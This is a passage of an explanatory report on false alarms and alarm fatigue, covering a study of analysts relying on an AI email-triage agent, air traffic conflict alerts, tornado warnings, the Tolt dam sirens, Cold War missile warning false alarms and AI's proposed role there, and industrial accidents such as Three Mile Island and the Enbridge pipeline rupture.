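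Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts missed 46% of the threats it had called harmless, while the control group missed 17% of them. The agent's false alarms misled analysts much less. Analysts who saw the verdicts accepted 54% of the false alarms, and the control group wrongly flagged 48% of the same emails, a gap that could easily be chance. Analysts had reason to trust the "not malicious" verdicts more, because Bono had told them that these were right 95% of the time and that "malicious" verdicts were right 80% of the time.

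Trusting the agent when it called an email harmless also gained analysts points on balance. They earned four points for identifying a malicious email and one for identifying a harmless one. With the agent's help, they correctly cleared 86% of the harmless emails that it had called harmless, compared with 65% in the control group. That gave them about four more correct answers, and so four more points, per queue, while the extra malicious emails they missed lost them about 1.2 points. Trusting the agent would have lowered their scores only if identifying a malicious email had been worth more than about 14 times as many points as identifying a harmless one.

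Bono concludes that analysts gain little from reviewing emails that the agent has judged harmless, since they tend to agree with it anyway. Skipping this review may be sensible for an office that receives hundreds of suspicious emails a week. But the analysts caught 54% of the threats the agent had missed, and nobody would have caught these if the agent had closed the emails without review.

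## Does repeated false warning weaken response outside the laboratory?

Air traffic controllers seem to handle true alerts just as well at facilities with many false alerts as at facilities with few. The evidence on tornado warnings is mixed, and residents below one American dam say they have learned to stay at home after repeated false sirens. Differences in how easily the three groups can check whether an alarm is true may explain much of the variation in these findings.

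### Air traffic controllers

A conflict alert appears on an air traffic controller's radar display when software predicts that two aircraft will soon come closer together than the rules allow. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar tracks around 497 of these alerts at five facilities. The researchers counted a change in an aircraft's path as a response and measured how quickly each response came.

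About 47% of the air traffic alerts were false. The facilities with the most false alerts didn't have more late or missing responses, or more cases of aircraft coming too close together. This suggests that false alerts hadn't taught controllers to ignore true ones.

Controllers often acted before the alert appeared, which Wickens and colleagues call anticipatory behaviour. A controller monitors the same traffic as the software and may already have told a pilot to turn. Until the aircraft turns, software that projects its current path will still predict a conflict.

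This makes a cry-wolf effect hard to detect. A controller who ignored alerts but still spotted every conflict on the radar would look like one who trusted them. The result therefore gives more support to the claim that false alerts did not make traffic less safe than to the claim that controllers still believed the alerts. The comparison also covers only five facilities. If each counts as one data point, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

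The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) studied its own alerts after several incidents in which controllers seemed not to have responded properly to them. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) examined 607 conflict alerts and 178 warnings of low-flying aircraft, using voice recordings and radar data. Controllers did nothing about 62% of the conflict alerts at en-route centres, which handle aircraft between airports, and 44% of those at terminal facilities, which handle them near airports. None of these unanswered alerts led to an operational error, the FAA's term for a controller letting aircraft get too close. When controllers did respond to a conflict, they acted before the alert 67% of the time.

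The FAA researchers published two estimates of how many alerts were unnecessary. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) gave 62% for en-route conflict alerts and 44% for terminal ones, the same as the shares that got no response. The 2007 report gave a range of 81–87%, apparently because it also counted alerts that appeared after the controller had already acted. At en-route centres, adding 67% of the remaining 38% to the 62% gives 87%, and the same calculation with the terminal figures gives 81%.

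Most of these were nuisance alerts, and Allendoerfer and colleagues warn that so many may desensitise controllers and lead to poor responses to real conflicts. Their data don't show this happening but can't rule it out. The sample contained roughly 300 unanswered conflict alerts, so even if none was an error, the true error rate could be as high as 1%. The two studies may overlap, because both used five en-route facilities and Wickens commented on the FAA's analysis.

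*The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) covers a system in West Africa that produced far fewer true alerts than those in the two American samples. It raised 315 conflict alerts in 11 months, and experts judged 313 of them false, so controllers received about one false alert a day and one true alert every five or six months. Two true alerts are too few to show whether controllers had become slower to respond, but these conditions are closer than those in either American sample to what an operator at a power plant or waterworks would face.

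### Tornado warnings

Most people who receive a tornado warning can't check a radar display for the danger as a controller can. About three in four US warnings are still false, meaning that no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in force.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, the economists Simmons and Sutter (2009) looked for an effect of false warnings on tornado deaths and injuries from 1986 to 2004. If people respond less where more warnings are false, tornadoes there should kill or injure more people than similar tornadoes elsewhere. They used regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of one factor while holding the other measured factors constant.

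They found that expected deaths were 12–29% higher and expected injuries 14–32% higher when an area's false-alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher, a typical amount of variation between areas. The result was similar when they calculated the ratio over areas of different sizes or periods of different lengths. They also estimated that a fall in the national ratio during those years had reduced deaths by 4–11%.

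Simmons and Sutter concluded that forecasters would not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by missing more tornadoes to avoid false alarms, because the harm from extra false alarms was about as large as the benefit of earlier warnings.

However, casualties are an indirect measure of how people respond. Tornadoes may be harder to forecast in some areas, and forecasters there might issue more false warnings and also warn of real tornadoes later or less precisely. More people would then die even if everyone took every warning seriously. A regression can correct for these differences between areas only to the extent that researchers have measured them.

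*Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) compared what people said they had done during a recent tornado or tornado warning in their area with their county's false-alarm ratio over the previous three years. The researchers completed 804 household telephone interviews after 17 weather events between 2008 and 2010, each within about a month of the event.

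People in counties with higher ratios were less likely to have taken any protective action. The regression coefficient was −0.020 for each percentage point, which means that a ratio 10 points higher multiplied the odds of acting by

$$e^{-0.020\times 10}\approx 0.82$$

If half the people in one county acted, about 45% would be expected to act in an otherwise similar county with a ratio 10 points higher. The estimated effect on taking shelter was larger, with the same 10-point difference reducing the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing by about 39%.

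People seemed unaware of the false alarms that appeared to influence them. When asked to rate how often false alarms occurred in their area, from 1 (never) to 10, 65% of people answered 1 or 2, although more than half of warnings were false in most of the counties. People who thought false alarms were more common were no less likely to act. People may have learned from experience without being able to estimate the false alarm rate, or something else about the counties where a larger share of warnings were false may explain why fewer people acted there.

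The effect is less certain than 804 interviews might suggest. Everyone interviewed after the same event had the same county ratio, so the study in effect compares 17 places. The analysis appears to treat each person as an independent case, which would overstate the certainty of the result. In addition, 11% of the households in the sample took part, and 31% of respondents were over 65. Trainor and colleagues urge "significant caution" about the finding.

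People without a family emergency plan were also much less likely to act. The regression would predict an equally large difference from a false-alarm ratio 38 points higher. Households that make plans may be more careful to begin with, so giving everyone a plan might not have the same effect.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, reached the opposite conclusion from four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. Neither a county's actual false-alarm ratio nor the number of warnings it had received predicted whether people took protective action. As in the earlier survey, people thought warnings were more accurate than they were. Those who believed more warnings were false were more likely to say they took shelter.

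The larger sample doesn't settle the matter. The southeast has many tornadoes, and people there may take warnings seriously for reasons that have little to do with accuracy, such as having seen the damage. If false alarm ratios vary less within one region than across the country, an effect would also be harder to detect. But comparing people in a single region avoids some of the differences in climate, housing and experience that could have biased the national studies.

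Casualty records don't depend on memory or honesty, but they don't show who ignored a warning. Surveys cover behaviour, but they rely on people's own accounts and can't include anyone who died. The two studies that found an effect used different data, which makes the effect more plausible, but local differences in forecasting or housing could have affected both. False alarms probably reduce response to tornado warnings somewhat in some places. Even in the study with the clearest effect on behaviour, many people still acted on warnings although most were false.

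### The sirens below the Tolt dam

Carnation, a town of about 2,200 people in Washington State, lies 14 river miles below a 200-foot dam. Seattle owns the dam, which supplies about 30% of the area's drinking water, and operates sirens to warn Carnation if the dam fails. For decades, the sirens sounded a test every Wednesday at noon. Residents knew that a siren at any other time meant they should go to higher ground.

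At about 11:15 am on Tuesday 28 July 2020, the sirens sounded and a recorded voice announced that the Tolt dam had failed. According to *Independent Review of the Tolt Early Warning System and Dam Safety* (Baker, Sorensen and colleagues, 2025), Carnation officials called Seattle, got no answer, and told their staff that the warning was real. Traffic blocked the few roads out of town, so some people drove through yards and others left their cars and walked.

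The dam was intact. During maintenance, someone had drilled a hole in a panel near a backup controller, and metal shavings had probably caused a short circuit. Seattle's control room received no notice that the sirens were sounding, and its staff couldn't turn them off. An emergency dispatcher got through to Seattle at 11:24 and learned that the alarm was false. Police and firefighters were telling residents so by 11:30, but automated phone calls didn't go out until 11:49. The sirens sounded for 38 minutes.

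Seattle was already planning to replace the old sirens and then sped up the work, which led to more false alarms. In August 2023, a technician pressed the wrong button and set off a siren for about four seconds. The magazine Nautilus counts eight false alarms in four years. Baker and colleagues list more than 15 incidents, but these include missed tests and mistaken reports.

One of those mistaken reports came in June 2023, when residents apparently heard a Girl Scout camp's siren and reported a false alarm. Seattle's operators sent a command to silence the dam sirens, which hadn't been sounding. Because of a programming error, the command made the old sirens broadcast noises like a fax machine's, and officials then announced a false alarm.

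The last false alarm came on 27 March 2024, after the new sirens had replaced the old ones. An employee of the siren manufacturer connected to the system from Illinois, where the time is two hours ahead. The software used the clock on his computer, so it started the Wednesday noon test at 10 am local time. Many people couldn't understand the recorded message, and some began to evacuate.

None of these alarms came from the instruments that monitor the dam, so better detection would not have prevented them. Those instruments gave false readings once, in December 1994. Seattle's staff began an emergency response, but the sirens did not sound.

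Mayor Jim Ribail told the local newspaper, the Valley Record, that he went to the town's evacuation site during three of the false alarms and "no one showed up" (*A Tolt Dam failure is unlikely, but not impossible*, 2025). A resident named Hozjan told the television station KIRO 7, "We sit at home now and we wait to see if it's real." Collienne Becker, who had expected to die in July 2020, told Nautilus that she would still panic but would wait to find out whether the alarm was real.

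Nobody counted how many people evacuated each time, so these accounts are not a measure of how the response changed. Some people may have driven elsewhere instead of going to the site, and a four-second siren may have been too short to make anyone leave for higher ground. Some people started to leave in March 2024, so the sirens had not lost all their effect. The director of the town's senior centre told Nautilus that the first false alarm had left her organisation better prepared.

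Waiting may also be a reasonable response. Engineers estimate that the dam has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in any year. With two false alarms a year, there would be about 20,000 false alarms for each real one. A flood would take at least an hour and a half to reach the town, so people who spent ten minutes checking would normally still have time to escape. In July 2020, someone who waited 15 minutes might have heard from the police that the alarm was false and avoided the traffic.

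That strategy depends on having a reliable way to check. The City of Carnation's *Comments on Third-Party Assessment of the Tolt Dam Early Warning System* (2025) notes that the town has no cell tower of its own, which makes phone alerts less dependable. No one had worked out how long it would take to evacuate the town either, so residents can't know how long they can safely wait.

Seattle switched off the sirens after the March 2024 alarm. FERC, which regulates the dam's safety, wrote that frequent tests and false alarms had made the system "clearly" detrimental to public safety. Baker and colleagues estimated that detecting and confirming a failure and starting to warn the public would take about 7 minutes with sirens and 13 minutes without them. They recommended either removing the sirens or simplifying them. A person would have to activate the simpler sirens, which would have no recorded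 voice, and the sound would be a signal for residents to look for official information instead of leaving immediately.

Carnation wanted to keep its sirens, partly for hikers and others who might not receive a phone alert. Seattle reconnected them in November 2025 and agreed to pay the town $500,000, some of it for an evacuation study. Seattle now tests the sirens aloud once a year instead of every week, according to Seattle Public Utilities' *Tolt Dam Early Warning System*. In *Be Dam Ready*, the City of Carnation announced the first of these tests along with an evacuation drill, and told residents to expect spoken messages, which the reviewers had suggested removing.

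A yearly test is less likely to teach people to ignore the sirens, but it also gives them less practice in recognising the sound, and faults may go unnoticed for longer. Some residents may not know which system they have. The new sirens had been in place since 2023, but when Seattle began removing the old equipment in March 2026, one resident asked online whether the town had a new system, according to Valley Record's *Old Tolt Dam Early Warning System taken out of Carnation* (2026).

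### Why the findings disagree

The three groups differ in several ways that could affect how they respond.

| | Air traffic controllers | People under tornado warnings | Residents of Carnation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of alarms that were false | About 47% in one US sample | About 75% | All |
| Who responds | Trained professionals | The public | The public |
| Ways to check | Radar and contact with pilots | Weather reports, sometimes the sky | Very few in July 2020 |
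| Usual response | An instruction to a pilot | Taking shelter | Leaving town |
| Explanation of false alarms | Often visible on the radar | No official notice | Given, but often late |
| Effect of false alarms | None found | Disputed | Residents say they wait at home |

The most important difference is probably that controllers can check each conflict for themselves, so they don't have to decide whether to trust the alert. This fits the laboratory finding that people rarely ignored unreliable alarms when a quick check was possible. People in Carnation wanted to check too, but many had to rely on neighbours or social media. Becker first heard from a passing driver, who had read it on Facebook, that the 2020 alarm was false.

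The effort of responding may have the same effect. A pilot can follow an instruction in seconds, while evacuating Carnation meant gathering children and pets and driving into a traffic jam. Someone who has done that for nothing has more reason to hesitate next time. But none of the field studies measured this effort, so its influence on later responses is a guess.

Explaining a false alarm may help or harm a warning system's reputation, depending on what caused the alarm. Baker and colleagues distinguish near misses from malfunctions. In one near miss, in February 2017, about 180,000 people in California evacuated because erosion threatened a spillway at the Oroville Dam, but the spillway held. Research on similar events suggests that these warnings don't damage trust, since people can see that the danger was real. If the cause was metal shavings or a computer in the wrong time zone, the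 explanation may instead confirm that the sirens are unreliable.

Nobody officially tells the public when a tornado warning was false or why. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define a false alarm, 41% described a reasonable warning of something that did not happen, and 35% described a warning that was never justified. People who gave the second definition were no less likely to take protective action, so the survey provides no evidence that better explanations would have changed their behavior.

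A single false alarm may not stop people from responding to later warnings. Baker and colleagues cite a study which found that a false evacuation alarm below California's Casitas Dam in 2000 had not reduced people's willingness to respond. Sirens below the Baker River Dam in Washington sounded falsely in November 2024 and again in May 2025. Baker and colleagues report that residents evacuated both times, but they write elsewhere that the public's response to the second alarm is unclear. Frequent false alarms and tests seem to weaken response more, although the evidence comes mainly from interviews in Carnation.

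The type of danger also matters. Lim, who co-wrote the 2019 surveys, told Nautilus that people's response to tornado warnings in a region used to tornadoes may not show how they would respond to a warning of a dam failure, which they have never experienced. Tornado warnings are sometimes followed by a tornado, which reminds people why the warnings exist, but Carnation's sirens have never sounded for a real dam failure.

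The three groups differ in all these ways at once, so we can't tell from the field evidence how much each difference matters. An operator at a power plant or waterworks has the training and instruments to check an alarm, as a controller does, but like a resident of Carnation, she may never receive a true one.

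## What do the false alarms of missile warning systems show?

No missile warning officer has ever received a true alarm of a nuclear attack. American warning officers held about seven conference calls a day in 1979 and the first half of 1980, mostly about events their sensors had picked up. No known false alarm has led to a nuclear launch. In the best-documented American cases, officers discovered the error by checking a second source of data, but all of those cases happened when few people expected a war.

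### How missile warning works

Warning satellites compare the infrared glow of a missile's exhaust with recordings of earlier launches. Ground radars detect the missile itself a few minutes later, once it rises above the horizon. Because the two methods rely on different physics, something that causes a false alarm in one, such as sunlight on a cloud, shouldn't cause one in the other. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), who investigated a series of false alarms from June 1980, call this cross-check a critical feature of the American design in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*.

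A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly from Russia to the United States, and one launched from a submarine can take much less. Waiting for the radars therefore leaves less time for a decision.

In 1980, all the sensors reported to NORAD, a joint US and Canadian command in Colorado. NORAD sent its analysis to command posts at the Pentagon, at a backup site in Maryland, and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers. These posts also received data directly from the satellites and from one type of radar, so their officers could compare NORAD's analysis with that data.

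If anything looked suspicious, duty officers at the four posts held a missile display conference. If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, a threat assessment conference brought in senior officers and started protective measures, such as preparing airborne command posts for take-off. The last level, a missile attack conference, would bring in the president. SAC could order bomber crews to start their engines without waiting for a conference.

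### How often the alarms came

Hart and Goldwater counted the conferences over 18 months.

| Conference | 1979 | January–June 1980 | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 | 6.8 a day |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 | One every 3.7 days |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 | One every 4.5 months |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 | None |

There was about one threat assessment conference for every 960 display conferences. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), by the US General Accounting Office (GAO), lists five threat assessments instead of four because it includes an alarm on 6 June 1980. A White House memo written that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), places the alarm below that level, so four is probably right.

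The rate may have been higher earlier. William Odom, a White House military assistant, wrote on 21 June 1978 that a threat assessment call that day was the third of the year (*Daily Report Item*). Three in less than six months is more than twice the later rate. A computer error in a radar system caused the June call, which lasted seven minutes. Odom noted that this radar was one of the last in the warning sequence, which made an attack unlikely from the start.

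These figures include conferences that followed real launches or routine changes to the sensors, so they are not a false-alarm rate for the sensors. The conferences that followed real launches were nuisance alarms. In March 1980, for example, the Soviet Union fired four missiles from the Kuril Islands in a training exercise. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) reports that the possible path of one of them included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

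The routine count also leaves out errors in computers and communications equipment. NORAD kept no record of these before June 1980, though its spokesmen thought they happened two or three times a year. Such errors caused two of the four threat assessments.

### Exercise data at NORAD, November 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon showed a mass Soviet missile attack. The data came from software that simulated an attack to test NORAD's computers. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive's introduction to a set of declassified documents, reports that ten fighters took off, as did the plane from which a president would command a nuclear war, although the president was not aboard.

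The satellites and radars had detected no attack. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, says six minutes passed before leaders decided against retaliation. NORAD officers later told Senator Hart that they had thought almost from the start that the warning was very probably false.

Press reports blamed an employee for loading the wrong tape, but NORAD's commander later acknowledged that engineers could not reproduce the failure. NORAD had already asked for a separate computer for testing but had not received the money. After the false alarm it got a separate test centre, which GAO says cost $16 million.

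### A faulty chip, June 1980

NORAD constantly tested its lines to the other command posts by sending messages in the format of an attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In late May 1980, some of the zeros began changing to 2s at random. Investigators blamed a 46-cent chip in a communications device. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route and looked normal, and its officers could not see what the other posts were receiving.

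In *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, used declassified papers to reconstruct the events of 3 June. At about 2:25 am, the screen at Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed two missiles coming from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. Within about two minutes, SAC's duty controller ordered bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. The screen cleared, but at 2:31 it showed 2,020 land-based missiles. The Pentagon's screen showed 200 submarine-launched missiles at 2:37, and then 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly already landed.

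Officers had reason to doubt these numbers because the sensors showed no launches, the numbers didn't change as they would in a real attack, and each command post was seeing something different. Hart and Goldwater report that officers at all the posts recognised the error within minutes.

Even so, at 2:49 the Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, which lasted until 2:57 and set off further protective measures, including the takeoff of the Pacific Command's airborne command post. Hart and Goldwater say the call was meant to close the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds that explanation too generous, because NORAD had already reported that there was no attack.

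On 6 June, NORAD ran the same equipment again to find the fault, and the false numbers returned. SAC started its bombers' engines a second time and took 17 minutes to end the alert, although NORAD had rejected the data almost immediately.

Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter the next day that the failures had further weakened his confidence in the computers. In the same memo, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), he wrote that he was determined that repeated false alarms should not cause anyone to ignore a real one.

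NORAD then changed the test message so it no longer looked like a warning, and added a display of what it was sending to the other posts. SAC had required its duty officer to alert the bombers at any sign of attack. It now instructed him, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor readings first.

A well-known story about these years may combine two of the alarms. Robert Gates, a former defense secretary, wrote in his memoirs that Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, got a phone call at 3 am reporting 250 Soviet missiles. A second call raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when he learned that other warning systems showed no launches. Gates blamed exercise tapes, and the National Security Archive dates the calls to November 1979. But the time of night and the number 2,200 better match the June 1980 alarm,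 which was caused by a faulty chip.

### Sunlight on clouds, September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a bunker near Moscow where staff checked warnings from the new Soviet Oko satellites. The computer reported an American missile launch and rated the warning highly reliable. It then reported four more launches.

Sunlight reflecting off clouds probably caused the false alarm, according to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000). The satellite's designers had chosen to view the missile fields in Montana at a shallow angle, so that the long path through the atmosphere would absorb stray sunlight. But near the equinox, the sun, the missile fields and the satellite could line up so that clouds reflected sunlight toward the satellite. High clouds also had less air above them to absorb the light.

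Forden and colleagues inferred this from the geometry and had no Soviet report to confirm it. The inference fits the Soviet Union's next step, which was apparently to assign another satellite to watch the same fields from a very different angle. At least one of the two views would always be free of reflections.

Petrov reported the alarm as false under great pressure and without proof, and the popular account is that he prevented a nuclear war by refusing to believe the computer. He had been trained to expect hundreds of missiles in an American attack, and he had no confirmation from radar. However, Soviet radars could give only about 15 minutes' warning of a missile with a 30-minute flight, so the lack of confirmation proved little at first.

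It is much less certain that a war would have followed if he had believed the alarm. "Nobody would've pressed the button," Podvig said in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025). The alarm went automatically to several higher levels of command, where other officers would have assessed it. If they too had believed it, Soviet leaders would first have issued a preliminary command, which only made it possible to transmit a launch order. The leaders would then have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before deciding to launch.

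Podvig helped write the 2000 article that called the incident "all but disastrous", so he seems to have become less alarmed since. Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, thought it was the closest the United States had come to an accidental nuclear war. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, and Blair believed people throughout the Soviet system expected an attack. Podvig makes the stronger case about what the procedure required, but nobody can know whether frightened leaders would have followed it.

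Petrov's reasoning also wouldn't work for every false alarm. In November 1979, the test data simulated the kind of mass attack he had learned to expect, so the number of missiles would have made the alarm more convincing.

### Radar errors

The radars meant to confirm a satellite warning can produce false alarms too. In October 1960, the new American warning radar at Thule in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon, which the system reported as a missile attack. In January 1995, Russian radar operators briefly mistook a Norwegian research rocket, launched to study the northern lights, for a missile from an American submarine.

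In October 1979, a radar in Oregon mistook an old rocket body falling out of orbit for a submarine-launched missile. Colonel Odom received the warning call at four in the morning and wondered how to use the "four or five minutes" he thought were left, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

### Good safeguards or good luck?

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the system as a whole had worked properly in June 1980, because people recognised the computer's error and did nothing irreversible. Starting their engines protected the bombers from destruction on the ground, and an attack would have required many more decisions. In *False Missile Alerts*, Brown (1980) told Carter there was "no chance" that ambiguous computer data would lead to an action nobody could undo.

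A simple calculation shows why independent sensors are such a strong safeguard. Suppose the satellites and the radars each produce one convincing false attack a year, lasting ten minutes. If the errors are independent, the expected number of overlaps a year is

$$1\times 1\times\frac{10+10}{525{,}600}\approx\frac{1}{26{,}000}$$

where 525,600 is the number of minutes in a year. The two errors would then coincide about once in 26,000 years.

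The calculation fails if both sets of data pass through the same faulty computer. A false alarm could also coincide with a real launch, such as a missile test, so that a satellite correctly reports a launch while a computer wrongly reports an attack. According to a summary by the National Security Archive, the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan argued that the alarms of 1979 and 1980 could have been more dangerous during a Soviet missile test or a political crisis.

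Politics affected how people judged the alarms. US-Soviet relations were fairly calm in November 1979, which made officers sceptical from the start, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. Their scepticism was reasonable, because an attack is less likely in calm times, but the same reasoning would make a false alarm more believable in a crisis. Precautions could also alarm the other side. When reporters asked whether Soviet officers might react to an American alert and start a chain reaction, a US defence official said only that he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

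The absence of a disaster is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. No false alarm caused a nuclear launch between 1960 and 2026. By the same rule that applies to a detector with a perfect test score, 66 years without a disaster is consistent with a risk of up to about 4.5% a year. If the risk were 1% a year, the chance of getting through all 66 years would be

$$0.99^{66}\approx 0.52$$

The record therefore rules out a very high risk but can't distinguish a small risk from a tiny one. The near misses help a little by showing how many safeguards remained when each alarm ended. Several remained in June 1980, and the documents support Hart and Goldwater's view that the country was not close to nuclear war, but not Brown's claim of "no chance", which would also have to hold in a crisis.

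The record also doesn't show whether officers would have recognised a real attack, because someone who dismissed every warning would have been right every time. Hart and Goldwater raised this problem when they asked whether the command posts could have coped with a real attack that began with a burst of false data. The satellites have had more realistic tests. Albon (2026) notes in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* that they detected Iraqi missile launches during the 1991 Gulf War.

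### What this means for AI in missile warning

None of these false alarms came from a detector that had learned from data, so they can't be used to estimate how often such a detector would be wrong. They do show which errors a better detector could and could not prevent. Better recognition of missiles would not have prevented the errors of November 1979 and June 1980, which arose in test software and a communications device while the sensors were working properly.

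AI might help to find such faults. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) suggests using it to look for patterns in sensor data that indicate broken equipment. But NORAD could have caught the fault of June 1980 without AI, by comparing the messages it meant to send with those it sent. It added this check afterwards.

Of the false alarms, the Oko one is most like an error that a learned detector might make. The satellite's sensors picked up sunlight reflected off clouds under rare conditions that its designers had not expected, and the computer reported launches with high confidence. A detector trained on past recordings could fail in the same way if the recordings contained no such reflections. Forden and colleagues note that Russia later built a large database of natural events, which would help with reflections like those of 1983 but not with causes nobody has recorded.

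Developers would also have to train a detector on simulated attacks, because no recordings of a real nuclear attack exist. Such a detector might well have classified the false alarm of November 1979 as a real attack, because the data that triggered it came from a simulated attack.

AI could also make errors harder for people to notice. The numbers were obviously strange in June 1980, but Podvig asks what would have happened if officers had instead seen an assessment written by a sophisticated AI system. Calling NORAD might not have helped if nobody there knew how the system had reached its conclusion. A program that merges satellite and radar data could hide a disagreement between them unless officers can see each source separately.

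US officials have nevertheless been planning a larger role for AI. *Space Force Adopts AI Framework to Strengthen Decision-Making* (Edwards, 2026) describes a framework, announced in March 2026, that includes tools to help missile warning operators identify the threats they are tracking. Bartley Stewart, a data and AI officer at the service's Space Systems Command, said that AI could speed up responses, reduce mental workload and increase confidence in the data. He presents these as ways to improve human decisions, but greater confidence helps only if the data are reliable.

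In September 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit asked companies for software to combine scattered sensor data into a constantly updated picture of missile threats. Peck (2026) reports in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* that the unit wants this picture "fast enough to drive operational decisions" and says existing tools struggle to tell apart objects that are close together. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports that senior military leaders also see a key role for AI in commanding Golden Dome, the planned American missile defence system.

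A change of sensors could also cause drift in a detector trained on data from the old ones. Albon reports that the Space Force retired the last two satellites of its original infrared warning network in September 2026 and is preparing to introduce a new system.

Faster analysis would help if it gave officers more time to check a warning. In June 1980, however, SAC already responded quickly, sending crews to their bombers within about two minutes. Its later remedy was to have the duty officer check the sensors first.

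## What do accident investigations say about alarms that were ignored or failed?

Operators of pipelines, railways and power plants, unlike missile warning officers, have received true alarms about the dangers they watch for, and some did not act on them. In seven accidents between 1979 and 2025, staff faced too many alarms at once, explained away a true alarm, had grown used to alarms, had switched off a warning, or didn't know that their monitor had stopped working. Fewer false alarms would probably have helped in two or three of these cases.

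### Too many alarms at once

At 4 am on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania stopped. The reactor shut down as designed. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure and then failed to close. A light on the control panel went out because the valve had received a command to close, but the operators thought it showed that the valve had closed. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours.

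During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The printer that listed the alarms fell more than two hours behind. The operators thought the reactor system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling within about five minutes, and roughly half the core melted. The presidential commission that investigated the accident blamed the operators' actions, but also their training and the design of the control room.

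Most of these alarms correctly reported effects of the same fault. They were nuisance alarms rather than false ones, so more accurate detectors would have sounded just as often.

A similar flood of alarms preceded an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. A lightning storm had disrupted the plant that morning. One valve stayed shut although the control system showed it as open, and liquid built up elsewhere until a pipe broke. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. If each alarm had taken only eight seconds to check, as in the experiment by Manzey and colleagues, the operators would have needed more than 18 minutes to check them all, even if they had split the alarms between them.

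*The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, says that the excessive number of alarms made the operators less effective. It also criticises displays that gave no overview of the process, and attempts to keep the unit running when staff should have shut it down. The 11-minute figure is slightly misleading, because staff had already had several hours to stop the unit.

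### A harmless explanation for a true alarm

At 5:58 pm on 25 July 2010, Line 6B, an oil pipeline run by the Canadian company Enbridge, broke open near Marshall, Michigan, in the last minute of a planned shutdown. Three alarms appeared almost at once on the operator's screen in Enbridge's Edmonton control centre, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012). A leak alarm followed within five minutes, after software that compares measured flows with expected flows found a large imbalance.

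At 6:05 pm, the analyst who interpreted leak alarms attributed the alarm to column separation, a pocket of vapour that forms where the pressure in a pipe falls too low. The alarm cleared within minutes, and two operators later said this ended their concern. But leak alarms clear after any shutdown because the oil stops flowing.

The next shift restarted the line at 4:04 am, and the leak alarm returned within eight minutes. A company rule required operators to stop the line if they couldn't resolve column separation in ten minutes, but they pumped for about an hour, partly because a draft procedure seemed to allow more time. The operator told a colleague at the receiving terminal that the line had either drained or was leaking. After the analyst called the alarm "false", a supervisor approved a second restart, which lasted half an hour. The two restarts accounted for 81% of the 843,444 gallons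 that escaped.

An operator on the third shift looked back at the previous day's data, noticed the large pressure drop at Marshall and told his shift lead. At 10:16 am, another shift lead asked a regional manager whether to send someone to walk along the pipe. The manager didn't think so, partly because "We haven't had any phone calls". Residents had been reporting a strong smell to the emergency services since the previous evening, but firefighters had not found the source. At 11:17 am, more than 17 hours after the rupture, a gas company worker called Enbridge to report oil in a creek.

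The harmless explanation was hard to disprove because a rupture also causes column separation. Oil leaves a void whether it escapes through a hole or drains downhill, and the software would indicate column separation in both cases. Staff also knew that the leak software was unreliable during column separation, so the rupture created the condition under which they disregarded leak alarms.

Other evidence pointed to a leak. If the problem had been column separation, a harmless void in the oil, pumping should have closed the void and restored the pressure. But the pressure just beyond Marshall never rose above 4 pounds per square inch. By the end of the first restart, oil was entering the line at about 396,000 gallons an hour, yet the terminal had received only 71,062 gallons in total. An analyst said column separation accounted for three of every five calls in a typical shift. But on Line 6B,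 staff had attributed only three leak alarms to it in the previous year, none of them near Marshall, where the land is fairly flat.
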